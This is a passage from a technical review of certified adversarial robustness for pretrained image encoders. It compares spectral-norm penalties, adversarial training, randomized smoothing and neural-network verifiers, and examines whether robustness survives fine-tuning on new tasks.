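Pretraining with the penalty gives by far the highest ACR in every column. On CIFAR-10 with a smoothed head, MoCo with the penalty has seven times the ACR of RoCL, and supervised training with the penalty has four times that of adversarial training. On SVHN, the factors are about 20 and 14.

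Training against attacks helped a little. RoCL's average certified radii (ACRs) are 1.2 to 1.7 times those of plain MoCo, and adversarial training's ACRs are roughly double those of ordinary supervised training.

Pretraining on STL-10 gave the same ranking. Qu and colleagues tested only the label-free methods there, because STL-10 has just 5,000 labelled training images.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10, CROWN | CIFAR-10, smoothed head | SVHN, CROWN | SVHN, smoothed head | Tiny-ImageNet, CROWN | Tiny-ImageNet, smoothed head |
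|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| RoCL | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| MoCo with penalty | 0.139 | 0.173 | 0.272 | 0.278 | 0.027 | 0.033 |

CROWN and smoothing usually give similar certified radii for the same encoder, but the two results aren't independent. Each method certifies only the head, and both use CROWN's bound on the encoder to convert the result to an input radius. If that bound is loose for an encoder, both radii will be too low.

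### What a radius of 0.171 covers

An ℓ2 radius of 0.171 covers a change of up to 43 steps (on the 0-to-255 scale) in one of the image's 3,072 values, or a one-step change in about 1,900 of them. Adversarial training's radius of 0.041 covers a one-step change in about 109 values, and plain MoCo's radius of 0.020 covers a one-step change in 26 values.

An ℓ2 radius of 0.171 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.171/55, or about 0.8 steps of 1/255. Ordinary image files store whole steps, so an image with this radius has no useful ℓ∞ guarantee. Even the largest average in the tables, 0.292, guarantees only 1.3 steps, while the attacks used in adversarial training can usually change each pixel value by up to 8. Some images have radii well above the average, but certified pretraining at this scale offers no guaranteed protection against the usual ℓ∞ attacks.

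### Smoothing an ordinary encoder

All the radii above depend on CROWN's bound on the encoder. Smoothing the encoder and head together doesn't require that bound. Qu and colleagues also tried this with plain MoCo, to see what a customer could achieve with an ordinary encoder service. The ACRs are again in ℓ2.

| Pretraining data | Downstream data | Plain MoCo, smoothed head | Plain MoCo, smoothed whole pipeline | MoCo with penalty, smoothed head |
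|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.020 | 0.157 | 0.171 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN | 0.011 | 0.226 | 0.275 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | STL-10 | 0.015 | 0.134 | 0.143 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.014 | 0.155 | 0.173 |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 0.007 | 0.244 | 0.278 |
| STL-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.033 |

In the first row, changing the certificate raises plain MoCo's ACR nearly eightfold, from 0.020 to 0.157. The ACR of the encoder with the penalty is only 9% higher. Its lead ranges from 7% to 22% across the ten-class tasks. It still has twice plain MoCo's ACR only on Tiny-ImageNet, where both radii are very small.

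Whole-pipeline smoothing also trains the head on features of noisy images, but this explains only part of the increase. With heads trained on clean images, plain MoCo still reached ACRs of 0.106 on CIFAR-10, 0.155 on SVHN and 0.088 on STL-10, more than five times its ACRs when only the head was smoothed.

Plain MoCo's low figures probably reflect both CROWN's loose bound and real weakness in the encoder, so the bound may not account for the whole factor of eight. Smoothing the whole pipeline creates a different classifier, and averaging over noisy images can increase a fragile encoder's actual robustness. Ordinary contrastive encoders are fragile. In Kim and colleagues' attack tests, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 pretrained with the contrastive method SimCLR fell from 91.25% to 15.30% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 perturbations of 0.25. Attacks on the unsmoothed classifiers would help separate the effect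 of the loose bound from that of the encoder's weakness, but Qu and colleagues report none.

The encoder with the penalty keeps a small lead, mostly at small perturbation sizes, according to the certified accuracy curves. This is presumably because the encoder receives a clean image when only the head is smoothed, so the classifier makes fewer mistakes to begin with. But the lead is small enough for tuning to matter. Qu and colleagues tried five noise levels for each procedure and kept the best. In a separate experiment on image sizes, which apparently used the default σ = 0.5 throughout, the encoder with the penalty had an ACR of 0.153 on CIFAR-10 instead of 0.171, a difference larger than its lead over plain MoCo.

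### Fewer queries and full access

If the radii are nearly the same, the better argument for certified pretraining is that it reduces the compute needed for each test image. Smoothing only the head cuts the number of calls per image from 100,000 to two, and the server time from about 73 seconds to one second.

A customer can also make fewer calls by using fewer noisy copies, but this makes the certified radii smaller. These are the ACRs for plain MoCo pretrained on Tiny-ImageNet, with the whole pipeline smoothed.

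| Noisy copies per test image | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.130 | 0.079 |
| 1,000 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.111 |
| 10,000 | 0.148 | 0.211 | 0.127 |
| 100,000 | 0.157 | 0.226 | 0.134 |

With 1,000 copies, the customer keeps 84% of the ACR on CIFAR-10. The server time should fall to about 0.7 seconds, slightly less than the conversion takes. So the saving in computation mostly disappears if the customer accepts somewhat smaller radii. The saving in communication is more durable, because 1,000 calls per image is still a lot for a phone or a car. (The provider could add the noise itself, so that the customer uploads each image only once, but it would still have to send back 1,000 feature vectors.)

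Qu and colleagues also measured how much a customer could gain from having the encoder's weights. With them, the customer can fine-tune the encoder and head together on noisy images and then smooth the result. This gave ACRs of 0.188 on CIFAR-10, 0.302 on SVHN and 0.151 on STL-10, which are 6 to 10% higher than those from smoothing the head through the service. The gain was also modest for CROWN.

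The CIFAR-10 result also suggests that this encoder leaves little room for improvement. Under smoothing, a frozen encoder with no robust pretraining has an ACR of 0.157, and fine-tuning every weight on noisy images raises it only to 0.188. By comparison, the 110-layer network that Zhai and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 from the start had an ACR of 0.556. Training on the test task gave that network an advantage, but a gap this large suggests that the encoder's size and accuracy matter more than the choice between these pretraining methods.

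Qu and colleagues tested whether the certified radii returned by the conversion service could help an attacker copy the encoder, since each radius carries some information about the weights. They extended StolenEncoder, an attack that trains a copy to reproduce the features the service returns, and found that the radii were of little use to it. The original attack produced a copy with 62.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Versions that also used the radii reached between 59.4% and 63.4%, even though they made twice as many calls to the service.

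### What the average hides

Qu and colleagues describe the ACR both as an average over correctly classified images and as the area under the certified accuracy curve, which counts misclassified images as zero. The second description fits the numbers better. Under the first, plain MoCo's 0.016 on Tiny-ImageNet would mean that the classifier typically gave the correct label to barely more than half of the noisy copies of a correctly classified image, which is hard to believe.

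On that reading, an ACR combines accuracy with radius, so very different classifiers can have the same ACR. A classifier with an ACR of 0.171 could be right on 68% of images with an average radius of 0.25 on those images, or right on 34% with an average radius of 0.5. The tables don't include the clean accuracies needed to tell these cases apart.

Sun and colleagues found that the ACR favors trivial classifiers, and the effect is large enough to matter here. A classifier that calls every CIFAR-10 image a cat is right on a tenth of the test set. With smoothing at σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, each correctly classified image gets the maximum radius of 1.9, so the ACR is 0.19. That is higher than every CIFAR-10 entry in the tables above.

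The encoders with the penalty have higher certified accuracy than the smoothed plain encoder at small perturbation sizes, so they have not collapsed in this way. But someone choosing an encoder also needs to know how much the penalty lowers clean accuracy, which the ACR doesn't measure.

### Was the comparison fair to adversarial training?

The certificates cover ℓ2 perturbations, but the two attack-based methods probably used ℓ∞ attacks in pretraining. For adversarial training, Qu and colleagues used the default settings of the public code, without stating a norm or a perturbation size. Mądry and colleagues released separate code for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 code keeps its settings in a configuration file, according to the instructions in *cifar10 challenge*. A later library requires users to specify both the norm and the size, according to its documentation, *Training and evaluating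 networks via command line*. The defaults were therefore most likely those of the original CIFAR-10 experiments, ℓ∞ with a limit of 8/255. RoCL's original experiments used the same limit, though Qu and colleagues don't confirm it for theirs.

An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.171 includes changes of 43 steps in a single value. The training attacks change each value by at most 8 steps, so the encoder would not have been trained on such large changes. Training against ℓ2 attacks might have produced larger ℓ2 radii. This mismatch probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the adversarially trained networks in Kim and colleagues' tests also resisted ℓ2 attacks quite well.

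The encoder's small size may have been a bigger handicap. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training needs a large network, but Qu and colleagues trained a small encoder to learn 200 classes under attack. That choice favours a penalty on the weights over adversarial training.

The tuning was also uneven. Qu and colleagues varied the weight of their penalty and plotted its effect on the ACR, but used only one setting for adversarial training. These limitations make the exact factors of 4 or 20 hard to generalise, though they don't make it likely that better adversarial training would have closed a tenfold gap under CROWN.

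### Whole-pipeline smoothing after adversarial training

The most useful missing experiment would be to smooth the whole pipeline for all six encoders. Qu and colleagues report this for plain MoCo but not for RoCL or adversarial training. Smoothing the whole pipeline raised plain MoCo from 0.020 to 0.157 on CIFAR-10, so RoCL and adversarial training might well match or overtake the encoder with the penalty.

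An earlier study by Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, fills part of this gap. They started from MoCo v2, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels, and trained it for ten more epochs on attacked images. They tried three ℓ∞ attacks, none of which needs labels. The targeted attack moves an image's features towards those of another image, the untargeted attack moves them away from their original position, and the contrastive attack raises the loss that MoCo v2 trains on. They also applied the three attacks to MoCo v3, which uses a small vision transformer.

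For certification, they trained a linear head on noisy ImageNet images and smoothed the encoder and head together, using σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies of each of 200 test images. They report the average radii as percentages, so 56.31% presumably means a radius of 0.563. These averages exclude misclassified images, so they are higher than ACRs as defined here.

| Encoder | Further training | Clean accuracy (%) | Average ℓ2 radius of correctly classified images |
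|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | None | 67.4 | 0.563 |
| MoCo v2 | Targeted attack | 60.2 | 0.730 |
| MoCo v2 | Untargeted attack | 59.9 | 0.752 |
| MoCo v2 | Contrastive attack | 57.2 | 0.776 |
| MoCo v3 | None | 68.6 | 0.132 |
| MoCo v3 | Targeted attack | 67.9 | 0.314 |
| MoCo v3 | Untargeted attack | 66.5 | 0.306 |
| MoCo v3 | Contrastive attack | 65.3 | 0.385 |

Adversarial training enlarges the certified radii here by 30 to 38% for MoCo v2 and by a factor of two to three for MoCo v3. Lower accuracy offsets part of the gain for MoCo v2. Multiplying each radius by the clean accuracy roughly corrects for this, and gives 0.38 without adversarial training and about 0.44 to 0.45 with it, a gain of 16 to 19%. This is within the range of the lead that the encoder with the penalty had over smoothed plain MoCo. The encoders and datasets differ too much for a ranking, but adversarial training no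 longer looks several times worse.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska emphasise a larger gain, a threefold increase in certified accuracy at a radius of 0.935. That is just below the largest radius that sampling can certify at σ = 0.25, about 0.95, so the comparison covers only the easiest images.

The choice of ordinary pretraining method affected the certified radius at least as much as adversarial training did. Among ResNet-50 encoders pretrained without adversarial examples, the average certified radius ranged from 0.389 for supervised training to 0.683 for AMDIM, a contrastive method.

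Models with larger certified radii also failed to resist a much stronger attack. Petrov and Kwiatkowska altered pictures of cats to make their features resemble those of dogs, and vice versa, then measured how often a linear head misclassified them. After 50 attack steps, the success rate was 76.4% against plain MoCo v2 and between 71.8% and 76.2% against the adversarially trained versions. This doesn't contradict the certificates, because the example attacks they show allowed changes of 0.1 in every value. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, those changes can add up to an ℓ2 length of nearly 39, about 40 times the largest radius that smoothing could certify.

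This experiment only partly replaces the missing one. The heads were trained and tested on ImageNet, the same dataset used to train the encoders, so it doesn't test transfer to a new task. It also includes no encoder trained with a spectral-norm penalty or with supervised adversarial training.

No later study seems to have compared all three kinds of pretraining under one certificate. The newer work covers parts of the question:

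- *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing* certifies encoders pretrained on noisy images after transfer to new datasets, and finds that models trained only on clean images have certified accuracy close to random guessing.
- Xia and colleagues certify three frozen encoders pretrained on images with text, including the widely used CLIP, without comparing them with adversarially trained ones.
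- *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (2024) tests a related spectral penalty on a much larger encoder, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. All the versions reached about 96% clean accuracy, and the penalty substantially increased the average size of the perturbation an attack needed.

The ResNet-50 result is encouraging for certified pretraining because it suggests that controlling spectral norms can still help for an encoder of realistic size. But the distances come from attacks, so they don't show how large a radius anyone could prove for that encoder.

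## Why does an encoder that resists attacks get such a small certificate?

An adversarially trained network can keep most of its accuracy under the strongest attacks anyone has tried and still have almost no certified accuracy. One explanation is that the network is robust but the proof is too loose to show it, in which case better verifiers would solve the problem. Another is that training against attacks produces networks that no computationally feasible proof can certify, so developers have to train for provability. Good evidence supports both explanations. Loose proofs explain most of the gap for small networks, while larger ones seem to need some training for provability.

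### How a bound becomes loose

A ReLU is unstable over a region of inputs if its incoming value is positive for some of them and negative for others. A stable ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero throughout the region, so a verifier can treat it as exactly linear. An unstable ReLU has a bend within the region, which causes most of the difficulty in verification.

Consider two inputs that can each lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and two neurons:

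a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Let the wrong class's score be a + b and the correct class's score be fixed at 2.5. Each neuron can reach 2, but a does so only at x₂ = 1 and b only at x₂ = −1. Their sum never exceeds 2, so the label is safe. Three ways of bounding the sum give different answers:

- Interval bounds add the two maxima, as if x₂ could be 1 and −1 at the same time, and get 4.
- Straight-line bounds, as in CROWN, put a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and b ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. In the sum, x₂ cancels, which leaves x₁ + 2, or at most 3. The remaining error comes from replacing the bends with lines. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for example, the lines allow 1.5 for each neuron, but the true value is 1.
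- Splitting each neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case gives four cases, and the network is linear in each. The largest value over all four is 2, which is exact.

Only the case splitting proves that the label is safe. But 30 unstable neurons could require about a billion cases.

In their benchmark of certified training, Mao and colleagues found that adversarial training leaves far fewer unstable neurons than ordinary training, and certified training leaves fewer still. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.1, networks trained with interval bounds had about a third as many unstable neurons as networks trained with EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training.

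Errors also multiply with depth. Mao, Müller and colleagues measure this with a ratio they call tightness, the width of the smallest box that contains the true outputs divided by the width of the interval-bound box. They prove that for a two-layer linear network with random weights and 500 hidden neurons, the ratio is about 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. Every two further layers of that width multiply the ratio by at most 0.056, so with six layers the intervals are more than 5,000 times too wide.

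PGD training hardly changes this. Mao, Müller and colleagues trained a four-layer CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ attacks of 2/255, and its tightness was 0.001. The same architecture trained with interval bounds reached 0.803.

### The same networks with better verifiers

If the certificate is small because the proof is weak, a better verifier should raise certified accuracy without any change to the network. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) tested this on networks trained without regard for verification.

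Their verifier replaces each ReLU, with input x and output z, by three conditions: z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) ≤ 0. Together these force z to be the larger of 0 and x. The exact problem is still too hard to solve, so the verifier relaxes it. The relaxation tracks the products of pairs of neurons, so it retains some information about which neurons can be large together. Standard solvers would need about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 neurons. Dathathri and colleagues found a method whose memory use grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, although it can take three hours per image.

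Certified accuracy on an adversarially trained MNIST network, for ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.1, rose from 0.4% with a linear-programming verifier to 87.8% with a tighter one. Accuracy under PGD was 95.2%, so the first verifier caused nearly all of the network's apparent weakness.

CIFAR-10 was harder, but verifiers have improved since. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) presents BICCOS, which splits neurons into cases and uses the cases it has ruled out to derive further constraints. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ attack size of 2/255. CNN-A has about 200,000 parameters and CNN-B about 2 million. The suffix "-4" presumably marks networks trained against attacks of size 4/255.

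| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified, linear programming | Certified, Dathathri (2020) | Certified, BICCOS (2025) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Mix | 74.2 | 5.8 | 39.6 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 67.8 | 26.8 | 47.8 | 56.0 | 55.6–57.5 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 80.3 | 2.2 | 32.8 | 54.5 | 64.0–65.0 |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 72.0 | 20.4 | 46.0 | 62.0 | 62.0–63.5 |

The two studies used different test images, so the last column gives a range where their results differ. The BICCOS figures are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 images and a sampling error of about three points.

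CNN-B-Adv-4 has a certified accuracy of 62.0%, within two points of its accuracy under attack. That is higher than the 55.99% that a seven-layer network reached after pure interval-bound training, even though CNN-B-Adv-4 was not trained to be provable. The networks trained against stronger attacks also have smaller gaps between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so adversarial training can itself make proofs easier.

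Dathathri and colleagues, however, saw a wider gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for CNN-B than for the smaller CNN-A, and in preliminary experiments the gap kept growing with network size. For the seven-layer PGD-trained network in CTBENCH, certified accuracy at 2/255 was still about zero, although that estimate comes from ten images.

### A certified radius without labels

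All of these networks are classifiers. Wang and Liu (2022), in *Robustness Verification for Contrastive Learning*, defined a radius for the encoder alone, with no labels and no head. They take an image x⁺ and a second image x⁻, called the negative. The encoder's radius is the largest ℓ∞ size at which every perturbed copy x′ of x⁺ still has features closer in direction to those of x⁺ than to those of x⁻. This condition is the same as

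( f(x⁺)/‖f(x⁺)‖ − f(x⁻)/‖f(x⁻)‖ ) · f(x′) > 0.

The part in brackets doesn't depend on the perturbation, so it acts as a linear layer with fixed weights on top of the encoder. Existing verifiers can therefore compute a certified radius as if the encoder were a two-class classifier. For example, if the two directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the verifier has to prove that the first feature stays larger than the second.

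Wang and Liu trained small encoders on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with SimCLR or with RoCL, which trains against attacks on the contrastive loss. The largest encoder has two convolutional layers, one linear layer and about 890,000 weights. They certified 100 test images with CROWN, using ten negatives per image, and also certified a linear head trained on clean images.

Both average radii increased with the strength of RoCL's training attack, so attack-based training does enlarge certificates, even though its loss has no certification term. This agrees with the ℓ2 results of Qu and colleagues, in which RoCL slightly outperformed ordinary contrastive training.

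Wang and Liu also measured how often the encoder passes the test at a fixed perturbation size. These percentages are for the largest CIFAR-10 encoder at one size below 8/255. β-CROWN is a stronger verifier than CROWN that can also use constraints from case splitting, and it was limited to three minutes per image.

| RoCL training attack (ℓ∞) | Certified, CROWN | Certified, β-CROWN | Passed under PGD attack |
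|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 26 | 91 |
| 4.4/255 | 34 | 55 | 100 |
| 8.8/255 | 52 | 68 | 100 |

The two RoCL encoders perform about the same under attack, but their certified results differ. The choice of verifier matters about as much as doubling the strength of the training attack, since β-CROWN certifies slightly more images for the encoder trained at 4.4/255 than CROWN does for the one trained at 8.8/255. The encoder's size also matters. At the same training strength, an encoder with about 105,000 weights withstands the attack just as often, but β-CROWN certifies 99% of images instead of 55%.

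The test is artificial because Wang and Liu made the negatives with an attack of size 16/255, to control how similar the two images are. At a test size of 8/255, even the encoder trained at 8.8/255 passed on only 1% of images. With natural negatives, the encoder trained at 4.4/255 gave about 90% of images average certified radii between 0.044 and 0.093, or 11 to 24 steps of 1/255.

Those radii are large because making the encoder confuse an image with one particular other image is harder than changing the image's predicted class. On CIFAR-10, the encoder's average certified radius was about ten times that of the linear head.

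According to the paper's main theorem, the encoder's true radius is an upper bound on the true radius of a linear head trained to separate x⁺ from its negatives. Even if the theorem held, it would not certify that the head is robust, because the head's radius could be zero when the encoder's is 0.07. The radius that CROWN computes is not an upper bound on the head's radius, because it is only a lower bound on the encoder's true radius. If CROWN certifies 0.05 and the encoder's true radius is 0.08, the head's radius could be 0.06.

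The proof also has a gap. It uses a lemma to get lower bounds on the robust radii of the encoder and the head, then subtracts one bound from the other as if they were the radii themselves. But if one radius is at least 5 and the other is at least 3, either could be larger.

The inequality can fail as stated. One counterexample uses an encoder that returns its input unchanged, a two-pixel image (0.1, 0) and a negative (1, 1). Changing the image to (0.07, 0.03) brings its direction closer to the negative's than to the original image's, so the encoder's radius is at most 0.03. A linear head with its boundary halfway between the original image and the negative keeps the label for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.47. The two radii differ because cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of the feature vector, while the head's output does. Wang and Liu's radius is still useful for comparing encoders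 without labels, but a downstream guarantee has to be computed with the actual head.

### Attacking the smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing avoids loose layer-by-layer bounds, but ordinary adversarial training doesn't prepare a network well for it. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that smoothing an adversarially trained network gives noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv, the paper's method, which trains against attacks on the smoothed classifier.

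The attack searches for the perturbation that most lowers the correct class's average probability over many noisy copies, rather than the one that most raises their average loss. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.1 on another. Pushing the 0.1 down to 0.001 nearly triples the average loss, from 1.20 to 3.51, but only lowers the average probability from 0.50 to 0.45. An attack on the average loss can therefore end up mostly worsening copies that are already misclassified. Cohen and colleagues had tried that attack and found it ineffective.

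For each training image, SmoothAdv draws between one and eight noise patterns and uses them to estimate the gradient for PGD or a similar attack. It then trains the network on the attacked image with the same noise patterns added. The attack is only a heuristic, and the guarantee comes from smoothing the finished network.

The figures below are the certified accuracies (%) of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, with the best model chosen separately for each ℓ2 radius.

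| Training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only (Cohen and colleagues) | 61 | 43 | 22 | 10 |
| SmoothAdv | 73 | 58 | 38 | 24 |
| SmoothAdv, pretrained on ImageNet | 80 | 62 | 38 | 25 |

Adversarial training therefore improves certificates a great deal when the attacks target the classifier that the proof covers. ImageNet pretraining adds seven points at radius 0.25 and nothing at 1.0. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained network on CIFAR-10, so the result doesn't show how a frozen encoder would perform.

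### Mixing attacks with interval bounds

The other way to combine the two approaches is to train with both attacks and interval bounds while keeping verification deterministic. Training with interval bounds alone lowers accuracy so much that the newer methods apply the bounds more sparingly.

SABR runs a PGD attack to find a damaging input and then computes interval bounds only for a small box around it. The box's half-width is λ times the full perturbation size, so λ = 1 gives ordinary interval-bound training and λ = 0 gives adversarial training. MTL-IBP keeps the full box but mixes two losses:

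loss = (1 − α) · loss under attack + α · interval-bound loss.

The two losses are no longer true upper bounds on the worst-case loss, but the final certificate is still valid because a verifier checks the whole region after training.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which replaces the attack term with distillation. A student network learns to copy a teacher, which is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. PGD attacks the student, and the student is trained to give the attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image. The interval-bound term is unchanged.

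The attack loss in ordinary adversarial training keeps falling as the gap between class scores grows, whereas distillation sets a finite target for that gap. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.2, the ideal gap between the student's two scores is log(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with interval bounds.

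The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations and the seven-layer network CNN7. The figures for interval bounds alone, SABR and MTL-IBP are from Mao and colleagues, and those for AD-CERT are from Melis and colleagues.

| Size | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Interval bounds only | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 |
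| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT student | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT's teacher | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| 8/255 | Interval bounds only | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.71 | 36.11 | 35.34 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT student | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT's teacher | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |

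At 2/255, the student's accuracy under attack is four points lower than its teacher's, but its certified accuracy is 65 points higher. The loss is mostly in clean accuracy, which falls by nine points at 2/255 and by 20 at 8/255. For every network trained with interval bounds, certified accuracy is within about three points of accuracy under attack, so a better verifier could raise it very little.

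AD-CERT's lead over MTL-IBP is only 0.67 points at 2/255 and 0.43 at 8/255. Melis and colleagues used a different verifier, α,β-CROWN instead of MN-BaB, which could account for some of the lead.

Smoothing can do better at small perturbations. The best network that Salman and colleagues trained in 2019 had 86.2% clean accuracy and 68.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ size of 2/255. They certified an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, which covers every ℓ∞ change of that size. The guarantee is probabilistic, and some of the networks they chose from had used extra data. At 8/255, the same conversion needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, where their certified accuracy is about 25%, below AD-CERT's 35.84%.

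### Loose proofs or missing structure?

The strongest evidence that the proofs are loose comes from the small CIFAR-10 networks. Certified accuracy for CNN-B-Adv was 2.2% with a basic verifier and 54.5% with a modern one, using the same weights. A tiny radius from CROWN is therefore weak evidence about the features of an encoder that size.

The case for training networks to have a structure that makes their robustness provable rests on results from larger networks and from distilling robustness from one network into another. CC-DIST, an earlier distillation method, trains the student to match the teacher's features instead of its class probabilities. With the same teacher and verifier at 2/255, its student had higher accuracy than AD-CERT's on clean images (81.04% against 79.21%) and under attack (69.97% against 68.38%), but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). Features that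 resist attacks better can therefore be harder to certify. The comparison may understate CC-DIST's certified accuracy, which its original paper reports as 64.60%.

Networks seem to need only a little structure to be certifiable, at least for small perturbations. Mao, Müller and colleagues list certified accuracies of 60.7% for COLT and 62.0% for IBP-R at 2/255 on the four-layer network. The tightness of these networks was only 0.009 and 0.033, so interval bounds would still have been about 110 and 30 times too wide. Pure interval-bound training gave a tightness of 0.803 but a certified accuracy of only 51.3%. Making the network slightly easier to verify and then using a strong verifier worked better than training it to suit interval bounds, the crudest kind.

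Building robustness into the architecture seems to help more at larger perturbations. SortNet, whose layers are designed to limit how far ℓ∞ changes can spread, has 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% clean accuracy at 8/255, ahead of AD-CERT on both. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is eight points lower than AD-CERT's.

Someone who wants to pretrain a large encoder has fewer options than these results suggest. The verifiers that worked on CNN-B already have difficulty with a seven-layer network, and every network trained with the hybrid methods here was a classifier tested on the same dataset it was trained for. Nobody has yet shown that a little interval-bound training would make a reusable encoder's robustness provable on a new task.

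## Does the robustness survive fine-tuning on a new task?

Much of the robustness survives if the user trains only a new head, but most of it disappears if the user updates the whole encoder on clean images without any precautions. However, encoders pretrained on a mixture of clean and noisy images keep most of their certified accuracy even when every weight changes. Fine-tuning against attacks restores robust accuracy, but it takes a lot of compute and gives no certificate.

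### What an update does to a bound

If the user trains only the head, the encoder computes the same features as before. A Lipschitz bound on the encoder covers all inputs, so it also holds for the new task's images. To certify a prediction, the user then only needs the new head's feature-space radius.

Updating the encoder changes its weights, so the old Lipschitz bound may no longer hold. Suppose an encoder has five layers, each with a spectral norm of 1, and fine-tuning raises each norm to 1.2. The bound, which is the product of the norms, grows from 1 to 2.49, so a feature-space radius of 0.3 now guarantees an input radius of 0.12 instead of 0.3. The updated encoder may be as robust as the old one, but the old bound doesn't prove it. Smoothing certificates also depend on the head, so the user has to recompute them after any training, even if only the head changed.

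An encoder with frozen weights can still change during fine-tuning, because a batch-normalisation layer divides its inputs by a running estimate of their spread, and training software normally keeps updating that estimate. If the estimate halves, the layer stretches perturbations twice as much. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *CARTL*, measured the effect on a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, whose last six blocks they retrained on clean SVHN images. When the running estimates in the frozen layers kept updating, the network correctly classified 4.9% of test images under a 100-step PGD attack of size 8/255 in ℓ∞. Fixing the estimates raised this to 11.5%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 95%.

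### Clean fine-tuning after adversarial training

In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) report early measurements of how adversarial robustness transfers. They first took adversarially trained networks of 17 blocks, reset the last few blocks and retrained those on clean images from the same dataset. Robust accuracy held steady or rose slightly when they retrained only the last blocks, then dropped suddenly as they retrained more. This suggests that the networks' resistance to perturbations comes mostly from the earlier layers.

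A ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet, with a linear head fitted on clean CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, reached 88.33% clean accuracy and 22.66% under a 20-step ℓ∞ PGD attack of size 5/255. With an ordinary ImageNet encoder, the figures were 90.49% and 0.01%. Robustness therefore transfers to a task the encoder was not trained on, but the same architecture adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch reached 53.11% under attack.

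On subsets of CIFAR-100 with few images per class, a frozen robust encoder with a head trained on clean images was more accurate than adversarial fine-tuning, both on clean images and under attack. With more images per class, adversarial fine-tuning was more robust.

The next table gives results for updating more than the head. All the encoders are wide residual networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, and the figures are percentages for CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues used 20 PGD steps and Chen and colleagues used 100, and their networks differed slightly.

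| Study | What changes, using clean images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Head only | 72.05 | 17.70 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | All layers, negligible penalty | 89.07 | 0.61 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | All layers, moderate penalty | 79.35 | 17.61 |
| Chen and colleagues | Last 4 blocks | 83.22 | 25.23 |
| Chen and colleagues | Last 6 blocks | 86.92 | 25.38 |
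| Chen and colleagues | Last 8 blocks | 90.82 | 18.54 |
| Chen and colleagues | Last 8 blocks, norms limited | 90.92 | 29.97 |

Training only the head isn't always the best choice. Chen and colleagues found that as the user retrains more blocks, robust accuracy first rises, because the classifier gets more images right before any attack, and then falls to almost zero.

The penalty in the table keeps the encoder's features close to what they were before fine-tuning. Shafahi and colleagues add to the classification loss a term λ · ‖f_new(x) − f_old(x)‖, the distance between the new and old features of each training image. With λ = 0.005, the network gained seven points of clean accuracy over the frozen encoder and lost almost no robust accuracy. But because the penalty compares features only on clean images, it doesn't limit how far a perturbation can move the new features. The attack results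 are therefore the only evidence that the robustness survived.

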